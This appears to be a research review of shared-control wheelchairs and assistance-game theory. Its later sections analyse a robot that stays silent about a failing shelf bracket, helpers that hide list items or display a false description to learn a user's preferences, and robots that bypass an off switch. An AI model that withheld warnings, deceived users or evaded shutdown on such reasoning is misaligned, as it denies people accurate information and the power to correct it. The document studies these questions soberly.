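| Collisions, all runs together | 27 | 158 | 18 |
| Participants who liked it best | 6 | 0 | 15 |

Shared control was about 20 seconds faster than manual control and required less than a quarter as much joystick use. Both differences were statistically significant. Path length and smoothness didn't differ significantly.

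According to the abstract, shared control led to significantly fewer collisions, but this holds only against the autonomous mode, in which the wheelchair hit something almost four times per run. (The earlier design paper had described autonomous driving as excelling at obstacle avoidance.) The difference between 18 collisions with shared control and 27 with manual control could be due to chance ($p$ = 0.126). Nine runs, five of them with shared control, ended early after a collision, and the researchers left all nine out of the figures for time and path length.

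The fixed order is another problem. Participants had been through the same corridor at least four times before they tried shared control, so some of the improvement over manual control may come from practice. Practice can't explain why shared control had so many fewer collisions than autonomous driving, though, because participants didn't steer in the autonomous mode. The most likely reason is that people stepped in when the autopilot was about to hit something.

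The participants felt much safer when they had some control. On a scale from 1 to 5, their median ratings on three safety statements were 4 for both shared and manual control, and between 1 and 2 for autonomous driving. The ratings for ease and efficiency are less reliable, because the statement numbers in the results section seem to run in the opposite order from those in the questionnaire. At one point in the results, shared control is easier to learn than autonomous driving, but in the discussion, autonomous driving is the easiest to use.

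Several participants complained that the chair responded late. When they pushed again, it turned too far. Xu and colleagues attribute the delay to the wheelchair's hardware. The weighting rule may have made the problem worse, because each extra push also gives the user a larger share of control, so the chair could go from responding too little to responding too much.

### Letting a correction change the route

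Zhang and colleagues developed a framework for mobile robots in tasks such as search and rescue. It lets the operator's steering change the planned route as well as the current movement. The robot starts with a path to a known final goal, but the operator may want to visit other places on the way, and the robot doesn't know where these are.

When the operator steers away from the path, the software takes the last 20 points of the route she has driven and works out her average direction. It then predicts that she will stay inside a cone in front of the robot. If $x$ is the distance along her direction and $y$ the distance to either side, the cone is

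$$0 \le x \le h, \qquad |y| \le \frac{r}{h}\,x$$

where $h$ is how far ahead the prediction reaches and $r$ is half the width at the far end. The cone widens with distance because her position is harder to predict further ahead.

Every half second, a learned policy decides whether to replan and, if so, how long and wide the cone should be. The software picks the obstacle-free point on the far edge of the cone that is closest to the final goal, then plans a path through that point to the goal. If the new path suits the operator, she can let go of the joystick and the robot will follow it.

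This method infers her intention from the robot's path, so it has the risk described above. Zhang and colleagues reduce that risk by recording only the points the robot passes while she is steering, and by clearing the record once the robot drives itself again.

They trained the policy entirely in simulation, on artificial routes that tend to keep away from obstacles, arguing that people usually prefer such routes. This is a reasonable assumption for a rescue robot, but a wheelchair user who wants to reach a desk, a sink or a bed has to drive right up to it.

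In the user study, ten people aged 21 to 25 steered a small robot by remote control, watching its camera view and a map on a screen. They had to find three markers among foam boxes in an area of about 5 by 5 metres before going to the final goal. The study compared the learned policy with direct control, which still included obstacle avoidance, and with a simpler rule that replanned every half second while the person was steering.

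| Measure | Direct control | Simple rule | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average task time (s) | 132.11 | 108.22 | 102.42 |
| Average time spent steering (s) | 130.30 | 57.37 | 51.59 |

The learned policy cut steering time by 60.4% and the simple rule cut it by 56%, so most of the benefit came from letting the robot take over a new route rather than from the learned prediction. The differences in task time weren't significant ($p$ = 0.061). Participants rated their sense of control higher with the learned policy than with the simple rule, but that difference wasn't significant either. They did the direct-control runs first, so practice may account for part of the gain.

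Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the method works poorly when the operator suddenly changes her mind, backs up, or looks into a place before deciding whether to go there. Wheelchair users do these things every day, such as when they back out of a lift or look round a door to see whether a room is free. Narrow passages are also difficult, because the robot may have to move some way towards the opening before the method can infer the operator's goal from its recent path. Until then she has to steer precisely, which is the task many wheelchair users would most like help with.

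The remote operators could see the robot's planned path on their screen, but someone riding in a wheelchair may not know which way it will go round a pedestrian. *Future Path Presentation to Passengers of an Autonomous Wheelchair Using Vibrotactile Feedback* proposes using vibrations to tell the rider. This might also work for a user who can't see a screen.

### What people who use wheelchairs need

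All 21 participants in the CoNav Chair study were unimpaired, and 20 had never used a wheelchair. Xu and colleagues argue that recruiting unimpaired people was the ethical choice for a chair whose safety was unproven, and they plan to test it with wheelchair users later. Their results give a reason to expect those users to respond differently, because participants with experience of a joystick or wheelchair were more likely to prefer manual control, and most people who would use such a chair have that experience.

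*Wheelchair as a nexus*, an interview study with older stroke survivors in China, found that participants talked most about moving a wheelchair independently. Four said they were frustrated that they couldn't control theirs. One man in a nursing home was afraid of losing control of an electric wheelchair. He thought a manual one was safer, but found it troublesome to need a caregiver every time. Shared control might let him manage an electric wheelchair, as long as he felt he was the one driving it.

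People with disabilities have tested some related technology. *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* evaluates a wheelchair-mounted robotic arm that helps users reach for things. In *Hands-Free Human–Machine Interfaces Using Piezoelectric Sensors and Accelerometers for Simulated Wheelchair Control*, older adults and people with physical disabilities drove a simulated wheelchair through a supermarket with a joystick or a hands-free device. The driving study shows whether people can give the commands, but not whether a machine should change them.

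Newer prototypes are still at an early stage. The one in *Towards Real-World Applications with an Autonomous Powered Wheelchair* (2026) can follow a person and come when its user calls. Its designers want to add shared control and stronger safety mechanisms and test it with more users before anyone uses it in cluttered or crowded places.

These studies can't show whether shared control makes people worse at driving. In the CoNav Chair study, joystick use fell from 61% to 14%, which means less effort but also less practice. The whole session took about 80 minutes, too short to reveal a gradual loss of skill. A useful study would follow wheelchair users for months and regularly test how well they drive without help. It would also need a comparison group without shared control, because a disease such as ALS can reduce someone's driving skill whatever chair they use. Any loss would matter most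 if the sensors failed and the user had to drive without help.

### Products on sale in 2026

The Strutt ev1, which a Singapore start-up launched in January 2026, avoids much of the inference problem by having the user specify the destination. She can tap a place on a screen or name a saved location, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore start-up Strutt unveils voice-controlled autonomous mobility device* (2026). The company's founder, Tony Hong, says she can also tell the device to go to the fridge, or just say that she wants some milk. The request for milk still requires an inference, since the milk might be in a shopping bag by the door.

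The ev1 has laser distance sensors, 25 environmental sensors and two cameras, and it detects obstacles up to 20 metres away. Hong advises users not to let it drive itself through the streets, because its sensors aren't good enough at recognizing traffic lights and moving cars.

Journalists have tried the vehicles at trade shows. The Straits Times reported that the ev1 stopped quickly when several people walked in front of it. TechRadar's *I rode in a self-driving powered wheelchair that avoids obstacles and people* describes a reporter's ride in September 2026 on a related model, the ev1c. The ev1c drives itself in a home it has already mapped, but outdoors the user steers with the help of automatic safety measures. A short ride shows that these functions can work, but not how often the vehicle misunderstands a destination or stops a user who wanted to continue.

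Texas Public Radio's *Innovative self-driving vehicle could offer independence to individuals with disabilities* (2026) followed Heather Albright, a potential user who is deaf-blind and has multiple sclerosis, as she tried the ev1. She mapped her apartment for it and took it for a drive outside, but she couldn't feel the button for choosing a destination because the screen has no raised overlay. Strutt's business director told the station that the ev1 is an "everyday vehicle" rather than a power wheelchair, a label that may affect which safety rules apply to it.

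LUCI is an accessory that adds collision avoidance and protection against tipping and drop-offs to an ordinary power wheelchair. It only slows or stops the chair, so it doesn't need to know the destination. The company reported in the trade magazine Mobility Management (2021) that LUCI always slowed the chair before a collision with a stationary object it had detected, and stopped it before contact about 95% of the time. It also claimed that LUCI's protection against drop-offs such as kerbs was more than 99% effective. All these figures come from the company's own tests, and the collision figures exclude objects that the sensors missed.

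In another of those tests, the user kept moving the joystick to try to hit the obstacle after LUCI had stopped the chair. LUCI prevented contact in about 90% of cases, and the company describes the remaining contacts as minor, such as a toe dragging against the obstacle. A dragging toe may be more serious for someone who has no feeling in her feet. Every prevented contact also counted as a success, although a user who keeps pushing towards a desk may want to sit at it.

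## Why can a helper with the right aim still let harm happen?

A wheelchair that turns away from the desk lacks information about what its user wants. A helper can also do harm when it has the decisive information and the person doesn't. In Tong's warehouse example, only the robot has the information that the shelf bracket is about to give way. The robot and the person share one reward, as in an assistance game, so an accident brings the robot no reward. In Tong's calculation, the robot still goes ahead, and the stack will probably fall.

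### What the grasp is worth

The robot can make its high-speed grasp at the top shelf or ask the operator first. She can stop the grasp only if the robot asks. A stopped grasp is worth 0, and the table shows how much she values each outcome of a grasp that goes ahead.

| Outcome | Value to the operator | Probability if the bracket is failing | Probability if it is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack topples and blocks the aisle | −1,000 | 0.70 | 0 |
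| Item drops, minor spill | −700 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Normal pick, instability later | 0 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Pick 30% faster, no incident | +500 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Faster, slightly misaligned | +200 | 0 | 0.15 |

The expected value of the grasp is

$$f(\theta,\omega) = \sum_o O_\omega(o)\,R_\theta(o)$$

where $\omega$ is the condition of the bracket, $\theta$ stands for what the operator cares about, $O_\omega(o)$ is the probability of outcome $o$, and $R_\theta(o)$ is its value to her. If the bracket is failing, this gives 0.70 × (−1,000) + 0.20 × (−700) = −840. If it is sound, it gives 0.80 × 500 + 0.15 × 200 = +430. The robot knows which column of probabilities applies, and only the operator knows the values.

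### Why the robot doesn't ask

The operator starts with a probability of 0.30 that the grasp is hazardous. On that belief it is worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 840 = +49 to her, so she would let it go ahead. She would stop it only if the probability $q$ of a hazard were high enough to make the average negative:

$$q > \frac{430}{430+840} \approx 0.34$$

This is the earlier threshold for stepping in, with a benefit of 840 for preventing an accident and a penalty of 430 for stopping a good pick.

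Tong first assumes that a question from the robot doesn't change her belief. Perhaps nobody has told her what makes the robot ask, or the screen shows the question as a routine request for approval. She would therefore answer with her belief still at 0.30 and let the robot continue. Asking lowers the payoff by 100, so with a failing bracket the robot's expected payoff is −840 if it acts without asking and −940 if it asks first. The robot therefore doesn't ask.

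Cheaper questions wouldn't solve this. If asking were free, both options would come to −840, because she would approve the grasp either way.

### Giving the question a meaning

Now suppose the robot asks only when it has detected a hazard, and the operator knows this. A question raises her probability of a hazard from 0.30 to 1, so she knows the grasp is worth −840 and stops it. A failing bracket is now worth −100 to her instead of −840. Averaged over failing and sound brackets, the robot's work is worth 0.70 × 430 − 0.30 × 100 = 271 to her, compared with 49 before.

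The robot can't count on the whole of that gain, because it doesn't know her values. Tong gives it two possibilities. With probability $b$ = 0.5 she has the values in the table, and otherwise she would want the pick even with a failing bracket. The expected gain from asking, compared with never asking, is

$$q\,(840\,b - 100) = 0.30 \times (420 - 100) = 96$$

The gain is positive whenever $b$ is above 100/840, or about 0.12. The probability of a hazard affects the size of the gain but not whether it is positive, because the operator learns from the question that the hazard is real.

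Tong's region of avoidable harm, which the paper calls a "slab", lies where $b$ is above 0.12 and the operator's estimate of the danger, $q$, is no higher than 0.34. There the robot has detected the hazard and stopping would help on average, but it doesn't ask the operator, because she would approve the grasp. At a $q$ of 0.35, she would stop the grasp if asked, so the robot would ask and the stack would stay up. A slightly more suspicious operator is therefore safer. A robot's good safety record lowers her estimate of the danger and can move her into the region. The average loss there is greatest just below the threshold, at about 108 per pick, and falls to about 3 if only 1% of picks are hazardous.

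### Why should she believe it?

The bad outcome sustains itself because the operator ignores uninformative questions, and the robot has no reason to ask informative ones if she ignores them. The same problem arises in what economists call *cheap talk*, messages that don't directly affect anyone's payoff. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) describes an employer who has to give a new worker, Sally, either a demanding job or an easy one. Only Sally knows her own ability, and both sides do best if the job matches it. She has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe her. But it can also be rational for the employer to ignore whatever she says, and for her then to talk nonsense.

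Farrell and Rabin call that second outcome absurd for people who share a language. Listeners start from the usual meaning of the words, then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. Tong's robot shares the operator's reward, so the operator would have reason to believe it, but its question has no usual meaning. If the robot could say "the bracket under the top shelf is collapsing", the operator would have far less to work out.

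A careful operator could also work out what a bare question means. Sobel's *Signaling Games* (2007) surveys *signalling games*, in which an informed player sends a signal and an uninformed one responds. One common rule for interpreting unexpected signals, the *intuitive criterion*, rules out any sender who could never gain by sending them. If the bracket is sound, asking can only waste 100 and risk losing a good pick, whereas if it is failing, asking could prevent an accident. By this rule, the operator should infer from the question that something is wrong, even if she has never seen it before.

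That inference requires her to know the robot's options and costs. *The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) cites experiments indicating that the criterion is relevant once players have had time to learn and adapt. An operator on her first shift hasn't had that time, so telling her what the question means is safer.

The robot also needs to include what it found when it asks its question. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants supervised the work of AI agents. They tested the code and looked at its output, but their checks could not have revealed a defect with no visible symptoms. Their confidence stayed the same across tasks, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. If the coding agent in Tong's software example finds the hidden bug but only asks the executive to check the change, she may look at it, miss the bug and approve the change with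 more confidence than before.

In *See Something, Say Something*, Oza, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a mobile robot in corridors and a kitchen. The robot describes the hazard in its message. It treats a knife in a kitchen as low risk and the same knife in a corridor as an emergency. Its detection accuracy was 80%, compared with 70% for a version that ignored objects' surroundings. The robot took about 12 seconds on average to turn a camera image into a message, so a warehouse robot with this software would have to delay its grasp while it prepared the warning.

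### When the robot asks too often

If the robot asks before every pick, the operator can no longer use a question to tell failing brackets from sound ones. Her belief stays at 0.30, she approves everything, and each pick is worth 100 less. Stopping every pick would prevent the accidents but also lose the good picks. With Tong's numbers, that is about 125 per pick worse than a robot that never asks.

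Tong's robot never misjudges a shelf, but a real one would sometimes ask about a sound bracket. Suppose it detects every hazard and also raises a false alarm on a fraction $r$ of safe picks. As long as the operator still stops the robot when it asks, extending Tong's calculation gives an expected gain of

$$q\,(840\,b - 100) - (1-q)\,r\,(430\,b + 100)$$

With $q$ = 0.30 and $b$ = 0.5, asking remains worthwhile until the robot raises false alarms on about 44% of safe picks. But this assumes that three in ten picks are hazardous, which would be alarmingly high for a warehouse. If one pick in a hundred is hazardous, the gain disappears at a false alarm rate of about 1%. At false alarm rates above about 2%, the probability of a hazard is below 0.34 even after the robot asks, so the operator is right to ignore the question.

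Rigos and colleagues study the same problem in evacuations. An authority receives a signal from a detector and decides whether to order people out, and they decide whether to go. The probability that a threat is real after the detector signals one is

$$\gamma = \frac{\pi\tau}{\pi\tau + (1-\pi)(1-\tau)}$$

where $\pi$ is how common threats are and $\tau$ is how often the detector is right. If 1% of situations involve a threat, a detector that is right 90% of the time gives only an 8% chance that the threat is real. At 99% accuracy the chance is 50%. Rigos and colleagues conclude that better detection can prevent much of the loss from repeated false alarms, and they point to the benefits of announcing drills in advance. The same advice could apply to a robot, since an unlabelled test question would teach the operator that questions often mean nothing.

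In their model, a higher penalty for giving an order also makes the authority less willing to order an evacuation on weak evidence. Similarly, the penalty of 100 in Tong's example discourages the robot from asking a useful question, but also from asking about a sound shelf.

People also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models a reviewer who approves requests less carefully as they pile up, and finds that sending her every decision can be less safe than sending only selected ones. This result comes from a model, not a study of people. Oza and colleagues similarly limit their robot's alarms to dangers it rates as medium or high.

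### Learning from accidents and ignored questions

Over repeated rounds, the operator can learn about the hazard even if she never infers anything from a question. Suppose the bracket is failing and the robot picks the item without asking. If the stack topples or the item drops, she knows the bracket is failing, because neither happens with a sound bracket. Even a normal pick is twice as likely with a failing bracket as with a sound one, so it would raise her probability that the bracket is failing from 0.30 to 0.46. Every outcome raises that probability above 0.34, the level at which she would respond to a question, so she would respond from the second pick onwards. But there is a 90% chance that she learns about the hazard from a toppled stack or a dropped item.

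Subtler evidence takes longer. Tong measures the operator's distance from her threshold in log odds, the logarithm of the probability for divided by the probability against. If $L$ is that distance, $\eta$ the average evidence from each round, and $M$ the most that one round can add, the expected number of rounds $\mathbb{E}[\tau]$ until she crosses the threshold satisfies

$$\frac{L}{\eta} \le \mathbb{E}[\tau] \le \frac{L+M}{\eta}$$

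Suppose, in the example of the executive and the coding agent, that users have trouble logging in on 10% of days if the change contains the bug and on 5% of days if it doesn't. Suppose also that the executive starts with a 1% probability of a bug and would step in once it reached 34%. Then $L$ is 3.93, $\eta$ is 0.021 and $M$ is 0.69, so she takes between 190 and 224 days on average to reach that threshold, and the software keeps failing in the meantime.

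The robot can speed this up by asking even when it expects the operator to approve. Tong assumes that the operator takes the question into account only from the next round. In the first round, the robot asks, she lets it continue, and the expected result is −940. After that, she knows what the question meant and stops every hazardous grasp, which loses 100 each time instead of 840. If a reward in the next round counts 0.9 times as much as one now, this policy is better than never asking when $b$ is above 0.13, slightly higher than the earlier threshold of 0.12.

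Tong compares this policy only with never asking, not with learning from outcomes. In the warehouse, asking early gains nothing because the operator will respond from the second pick onwards either way, and the robot loses 100 by asking a question she ignores. With the hidden bug, one ignored question could replace more than six months of evidence. Neither method prevents the first accident; only a meaning agreed in advance can do that.

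The model also makes accidents look easier to recover from than they are, because each round starts with the stack back on the shelf and the aisle clear. In a real warehouse, a blocked aisle would delay later picks, and an injured worker would not be back for the next one. However, the model exaggerates the losses from refusing a grasp, because Tong's operator can only approve or stop it. The two of them lose 100 every round by refusing the same grasp, whereas a real operator would send someone to mend the bracket.

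### If the robot could refuse

Tong's robot cannot decline the grasp by itself. A fixed controller proposes each action regardless of the sensor readings, and the robot can only carry it out or ask. An older machine with a safety layer added later might work like this, but a designer could usually let the robot do nothing. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) allows this in a related model, where the assistant can act, wait for the person's decision or switch itself off.

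Whether the robot should decline depends on the second kind of operator, the one who would want the pick even with a failing bracket. Let $v$ be what a hazardous grasp is worth to her. Tong only requires that it be at least zero. With a failing bracket and both kinds equally likely, the robot's options are worth:

| Robot's choice | Operator who would stop it | Operator who would allow it | Average |
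|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp without asking | −840 | $v$ | $v/2 - 420$ |
| Ask, and she understands | −100 | $v - 100$ | $v/2 - 100$ |
| Decline | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Grasping without asking is better than declining only if $v$ is above 840, and asking is better than declining if $v$ is above 200. But in Tong's outcome table a failing bracket never produces a fast pick, so the second operator would have to be almost indifferent to a toppled stack, and $v$ would be close to zero. The robot should then decline, which gains 0.30 × 420 = 126 per pick, more than the 96 from asking, and works whether or not the operator believes the robot's questions. The failure in the warehouse example therefore depends on the robot not being able to decline.

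Some of the problem survives when the person might have a good reason to accept the danger. Suppose the item is urgently needed medicine. The robot estimates an 80% chance that the operator would want the pick despite the bracket, in which case it is worth 300 to her, and a 20% chance that it is worth −840. Grasping without asking is worth 0.80 × 300 − 0.20 × 840 = 72, and declining is worth 0. A question she understands is worth 0.80 × 300 − 100 = 140. If she would approve whatever it asked, the robot's best choice is to go ahead, and one time in five it does something she would have stopped. (The figures for the medicine are invented.)

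Communication matters here because neither the robot nor the operator can decide well alone. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make the decision alone. A robot that knew how much the operator needed the medicine could do so, and so could an operator who could see the bracket. Their proof covers a single decision with a perfectly rational person.

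A robot that declines without telling anyone also leaves the bracket as it is. The stack may fall on the next worker who touches it, or the operator may think the robot is broken and send someone up a ladder to get the item. Tong's model leaves out this harm because only what the two have learned carries over from one round to the next. In practice, the robot should decline and report the bracket.

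### Would people act on the warning?

Tong's evidence consists of proofs and invented examples, with no human participants. One important difference in the nearest experiments is that the robot always gives advice and the person makes the decision. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), 54 people played a soldier searching a simulated town for gunmen. Before each building, a robot with extra information about the threats recommended going straight in or sending an armoured robot first, which took about 15 seconds. Participants decided for themselves how to weigh their health against time.

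In one experiment, the robot started without data on how people usually make this trade-off. Participants trusted it more when it learned and adopted their own priorities, but the team's measured performance stayed the same. In the other experiment, the robot started with a good estimate of typical priorities, and adapting to each participant seemed to make no difference to trust or performance. A follow-up, *Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), found in simulation that matching a person's values increased trust only when the task was risky. Its user study confirmed the benefit under high risk.

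The robot in the first study predicts that a person will follow its advice with a probability equal to her trust in it, and otherwise use her own judgement. Tong's operator either believes the question completely or ignores it, but this rule allows for partial trust. If she stops the grasp on a fraction $t$ of warnings and approves it on the rest, the expected gain from asking is 0.30 × (420$t$ − 100), or about 46 when she acts on 60% of warnings. The robot should keep asking as long as she acts on more than 24% of them.

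## Would a helper that shares our aims hide information or override a stop button?

Tong's warehouse robot stays silent about the failing bracket because it expects the operator to ignore its question. The best possible helper in an assistance game sometimes goes further. Emmons and colleagues prove that it sometimes makes the person's information worse by hiding some of it, and Garber and colleagues prove that it sometimes acts without giving her a chance to stop it. The helper has no selfish motive for either, since it receives the same reward as she does. The evidence consists of theorems, small worked examples and one simulation, with no human participants.

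### What counts as hiding information

*Observation interference* is an action that leaves the person less informed than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Covering a warning light is an example, but switching off a lamp to save electricity is not, even if the person then sees less, because leaving it on would use more electricity.

"Less informed" here means having a less informative signal. One signal is more informative than another if someone who has only the first could produce the second from it, perhaps with some random steps, but couldn't do the reverse. For example, a complete list is more informative than a shortened copy, because you can make the copy by crossing out lines but can't recover those lines from the copy alone.

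The best helper often reveals more than it has to, including its own failures. In an example from Emmons and colleagues, a helper installs software on a remote machine where logging is off, and the installation fails half the time. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which is worth +1 if the software is there and −2 if it isn't. Without a log, running the experiment is worth −0.5 on average, so she doesn't run it and gets 0. If the helper switches logging on first, she runs the experiment only when the installation has succeeded and averages 0.5, so the best helper switches it on. Training a system on people's ratings can have the opposite effect, because hiding an error message can get it a better rating.

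The person in this example could see everything the helper knows. Emmons and colleagues prove that every such case has a best pair of policies, one for the helper and one for the person, in which the helper never interferes.

### Passing on what the helper knows

The result changes when the helper has private information and can share it only by hiding other information. Suppose a person asks her computer for a list of the available versions of CUDA, NVIDIA's software for running programs on graphics processors. Of the ten versions that exist, some are available, and only some of those work with her other software. The helper knows which ones are compatible but can't tell her. It can only remove lines from the list before she sees it. She gets a reward of 1 for installing a compatible version and 0 otherwise.

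If the list shows four versions and only one is compatible, she has a one in four chance of picking it, but she always succeeds if the helper removes the incompatible ones. Emmons and colleagues prove that every best pair of policies in this game involves removing lines. The person doesn't need to know about the filtering, since she can install any version left on the list.

Whether this is interference depends on whether we look at one action or at the helper's whole rule. At the *action level* the helper is interfering, because a shorter list is less informative than the full one. At the *policy level*, we assume that the person knows the helper's rule. If she knows that it removes exactly the incompatible versions, she can tell from the short list which versions are compatible, which she could never work out from the full list, so the helper isn't interfering.

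The policy-level definition of interference also covers physical actions. If a helper knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the person changes only what she knows, so not trying it can count as interference.

Emmons and colleagues prove that best play never requires interference at the policy level. This is only partly reassuring, because it depends on the person knowing the rule. They say "interference" rather than "deception" because someone who knows the rule can still form accurate beliefs. Someone who doesn't know it may conclude that a missing version doesn't exist and tell a colleague so. The example leaves out this harm because she only picks a version.

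A simpler remedy is to let the helper write "install version 7". If communication is free and unlimited and the person plays her best response, the helper never needs to interfere, even at the action level. Emmons and colleagues don't think this fully solves the problem, because messages take time to read and people misunderstand them. Most users would prefer that an assistant searching the web return a summary, even though the summary leaves out nearly everything the assistant found.

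### Learning what the person wants

A helper may also hide information to learn what a person prefers. For example, suppose a person picks one of two computers in a cluster for a job. Some computers are built for graphics processors (GPUs) and others for ordinary processors (CPUs), and the CPUs come from either Intel or AMD. She cares a lot about GPU or CPU and a little about Intel or AMD, but the helper knows neither preference. Later, the helper must choose between a GPU and a CPU computer for her. Getting her favourite is worth 1 in her own choice and 10 in the helper's.

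Suppose both computers in the first choice have CPUs, and each of her possible preferences is equally likely. If the helper describes them truthfully, she picks her favourite brand and gains 1, but the helper learns nothing about her preference on GPUs. Its later choice is then right half the time, for a total of 1 + 5 = 6. If it displays one of them as a GPU computer, her choice reveals that preference. She gets her favourite brand only half the time, but the later choice is always right, for a total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

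So the best helper puts a false description on her screen. In principle she could make this unnecessary by using a code, such as picking the computer on the left whenever she prefers GPUs. But she and the helper would have to agree on the code, and she would have to ignore which computer she wants. Emmons and colleagues show that if she instead takes the option that is best for her now, the helper has to interfere at both the action level and the policy level. The helper doesn't need to interfere if the two can send each other free messages.

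This example is less convincing than the version list. Asking her directly would earn 11 minus the penalty for asking, which is better than the false description whenever that penalty is less than 0.5. Emmons and colleagues reply that a helper with many decisions to make can't keep asking, which is true in general. But her preference in this example never changes, so one question would settle every later choice.

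### Making the choice easier

People also make mistakes, and more information doesn't always reduce them. Suppose the person has to choose between two settings, or "flags", for a command. The worse flag is worth 0, and the better one is equally likely to be worth 1 or 7. The helper can show her either the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that only names the better flag. The helper has no private information, and someone who never made mistakes would average 4 with either document.

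Emmons and colleagues assume that the person chooses each option with a probability proportional to $e^{\beta \times \text{value}}$, where a higher $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. With two options whose values differ by $d$, she picks the better one with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta d}}$$

At $\beta = 1$ this gives:

| What she reads | Difference she sees | Chance of choosing correctly | Average value |
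|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, large difference | 7 | 99.9% | 6.99 |
| Manual, small difference | 1 | 73.1% | 0.73 |
| Summary | 4 | 98.2% | 3.93 |

The manual's average is half of 6.99 plus half of 0.73, or 3.86. The summary's average is 3.93, so the helper should withhold the manual. The summary leaves out that the choice sometimes barely matters, so she is careful every time.

The manual's length plays no part in the calculation, although Emmons and colleagues explain the result by saying that a long manual is easier to misread. The mistakes come entirely from the assumption that people choose carelessly when little is at stake. It's hard to see why someone who has just read that flag 2 is better would pick flag 1 more than a quarter of the time. An experiment with real manuals and summaries could test this.

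The helper would also need to know how error-prone she is. An appendix to the paper shows that the result reverses for people who make many mistakes. With these flags, the manual is better whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.77. At $\beta = 0.25$, the manual is worth 3.26 and the summary 2.92. The summary is never better by more than about 0.09 but can be worse by up to 0.34, so a helper that overestimates how careful she is could lose far more by choosing the summary than it could gain.

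### How much to hide

To see how these pressures combine, Emmons and colleagues simulated a shopping game with 30,000 trials for each setting. Each of five products has two attributes with random values between 0 and 1, and is worth their sum. The person sees one attribute of every product, while the helper sees the other attribute of some of them. The helper hides a fixed number of products, and the person chooses from the rest using only the attribute she can see. The helper's best strategy is to hide the products with the lowest values on its own attribute, counting any value it can't see as 0.5.

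In one test the helper saw its attribute for two products, and the researchers varied how error-prone the person was. The averages at the two extremes follow directly from the rules of the game:

| Products hidden | Person chooses at random | Person always picks the best she can see |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.35 |
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.33 |
| 3 | 1.13 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 1.21 | 1.21 |

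If a person chooses at random, the helper should hide all but one product, in effect choosing for her, even though she has information about all five products and the helper has information about only two. If she chooses carefully, hiding one product helps slightly, but hiding more prevents her from using too much of what she knows. The simulation shows the same trend between these extremes.

The other test varied how much the helper knew. When it had no private information, each product it hid lowered the average value. The more it knew, the more products it should hide, up to a point.

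The simulated person can't ask about a missing product or look for it elsewhere. A real shopper who noticed the gaps might stop trusting the list, but the game can't include that loss of trust because it lasts only one round.

### The off-switch game

Hiding information affects how well a person decides, but a helper could also prevent her from deciding. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) starts from a concern about machines with fixed goals. A robot that has to fetch coffee can't do so once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch even if nobody gave it a wish to survive.

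In the game, the robot has one proposed action, which is worth $U$ to the person. Only she knows $U$. The robot can act at once and bypass the switch, wait for her decision, or switch itself off. Switching off is worth 0.

Suppose the robot thinks that the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −10 with probability 0.3. (These numbers are invented.) Acting at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If the robot waits, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 7. The robot's incentive to wait is the difference between waiting and its next best option:

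$$\Delta = \min\{\,E[U \mid U>0]\,P(U>0),\; E[-U \mid U<0]\,P(U<0)\,\}$$

The first term is what the helper gains by waiting rather than switching itself off, here 7. The second is what it gains by waiting rather than acting at once, here 3. The incentive is the smaller of the two, so $\Delta = 3$.

If the person always decides correctly, $\Delta$ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad. The robot gains from waiting because her decision depends on what she knows about $U$. If lightning might switch the robot off instead, waiting would never be better than the better of the other two options, because the chance of a strike doesn't depend on whether the action is good or bad.

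The incentive shrinks as the robot becomes more certain. At a probability of 0.99 that the action is good, waiting gains only 0.1. A person who sometimes decides wrongly can easily cancel that out. Suppose she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, whether the action is good or bad, and the robot thinks it is probably good, with probability $p$. When the stakes are equal, as here, a little algebra shows that waiting beats acting only if

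$$e < 1-p$$

The robot should wait if the person is less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to give the toddler an off switch.

For a more realistic pattern of mistakes, they assume that she errs mostly when little is at stake and that the robot's belief about $U$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The incentive is then

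$$\Delta = \sigma^2\, E[\dot\pi] - |\mu|\,P(\text{correction})$$

Here $\dot\pi$ is how steeply her chance of approving the action rises with its value, and a correction is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term is what the robot gains from her knowledge, and the second is what it would lose if her corrections were random. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the analysis to any belief and any pattern of mistakes, because the normal distribution and this error model are usually unrealistic. Even in this general case, the robot's choice depends on only five summary statistics.

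If designers exaggerate a robot's uncertainty, it can't tell good actions from bad ones, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose from. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a special case of the assistance game and requires that a robot neither block nor cause its own shutdown, and that it work effectively the rest of the time.

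The off switch is also the robot's only source of information about $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that if the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, learn what she wants and then decide by itself. The switch therefore protects her only as long as she can tell the robot something it can't find out another way.

### When the helper knows something she doesn't

In the off-switch game, the person knows everything the robot knows. Garber and colleagues drop this assumption and find that the robot may not let the person decide whether to switch it off, even if the person reasons perfectly.

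In the main example, an assistant has code that will delete some files for a user. Her operating system is version 1.0 or 2.0, and only she knows which. The code was written for either 1.0 (legacy) or 2.0 (modern), and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

| Her system | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
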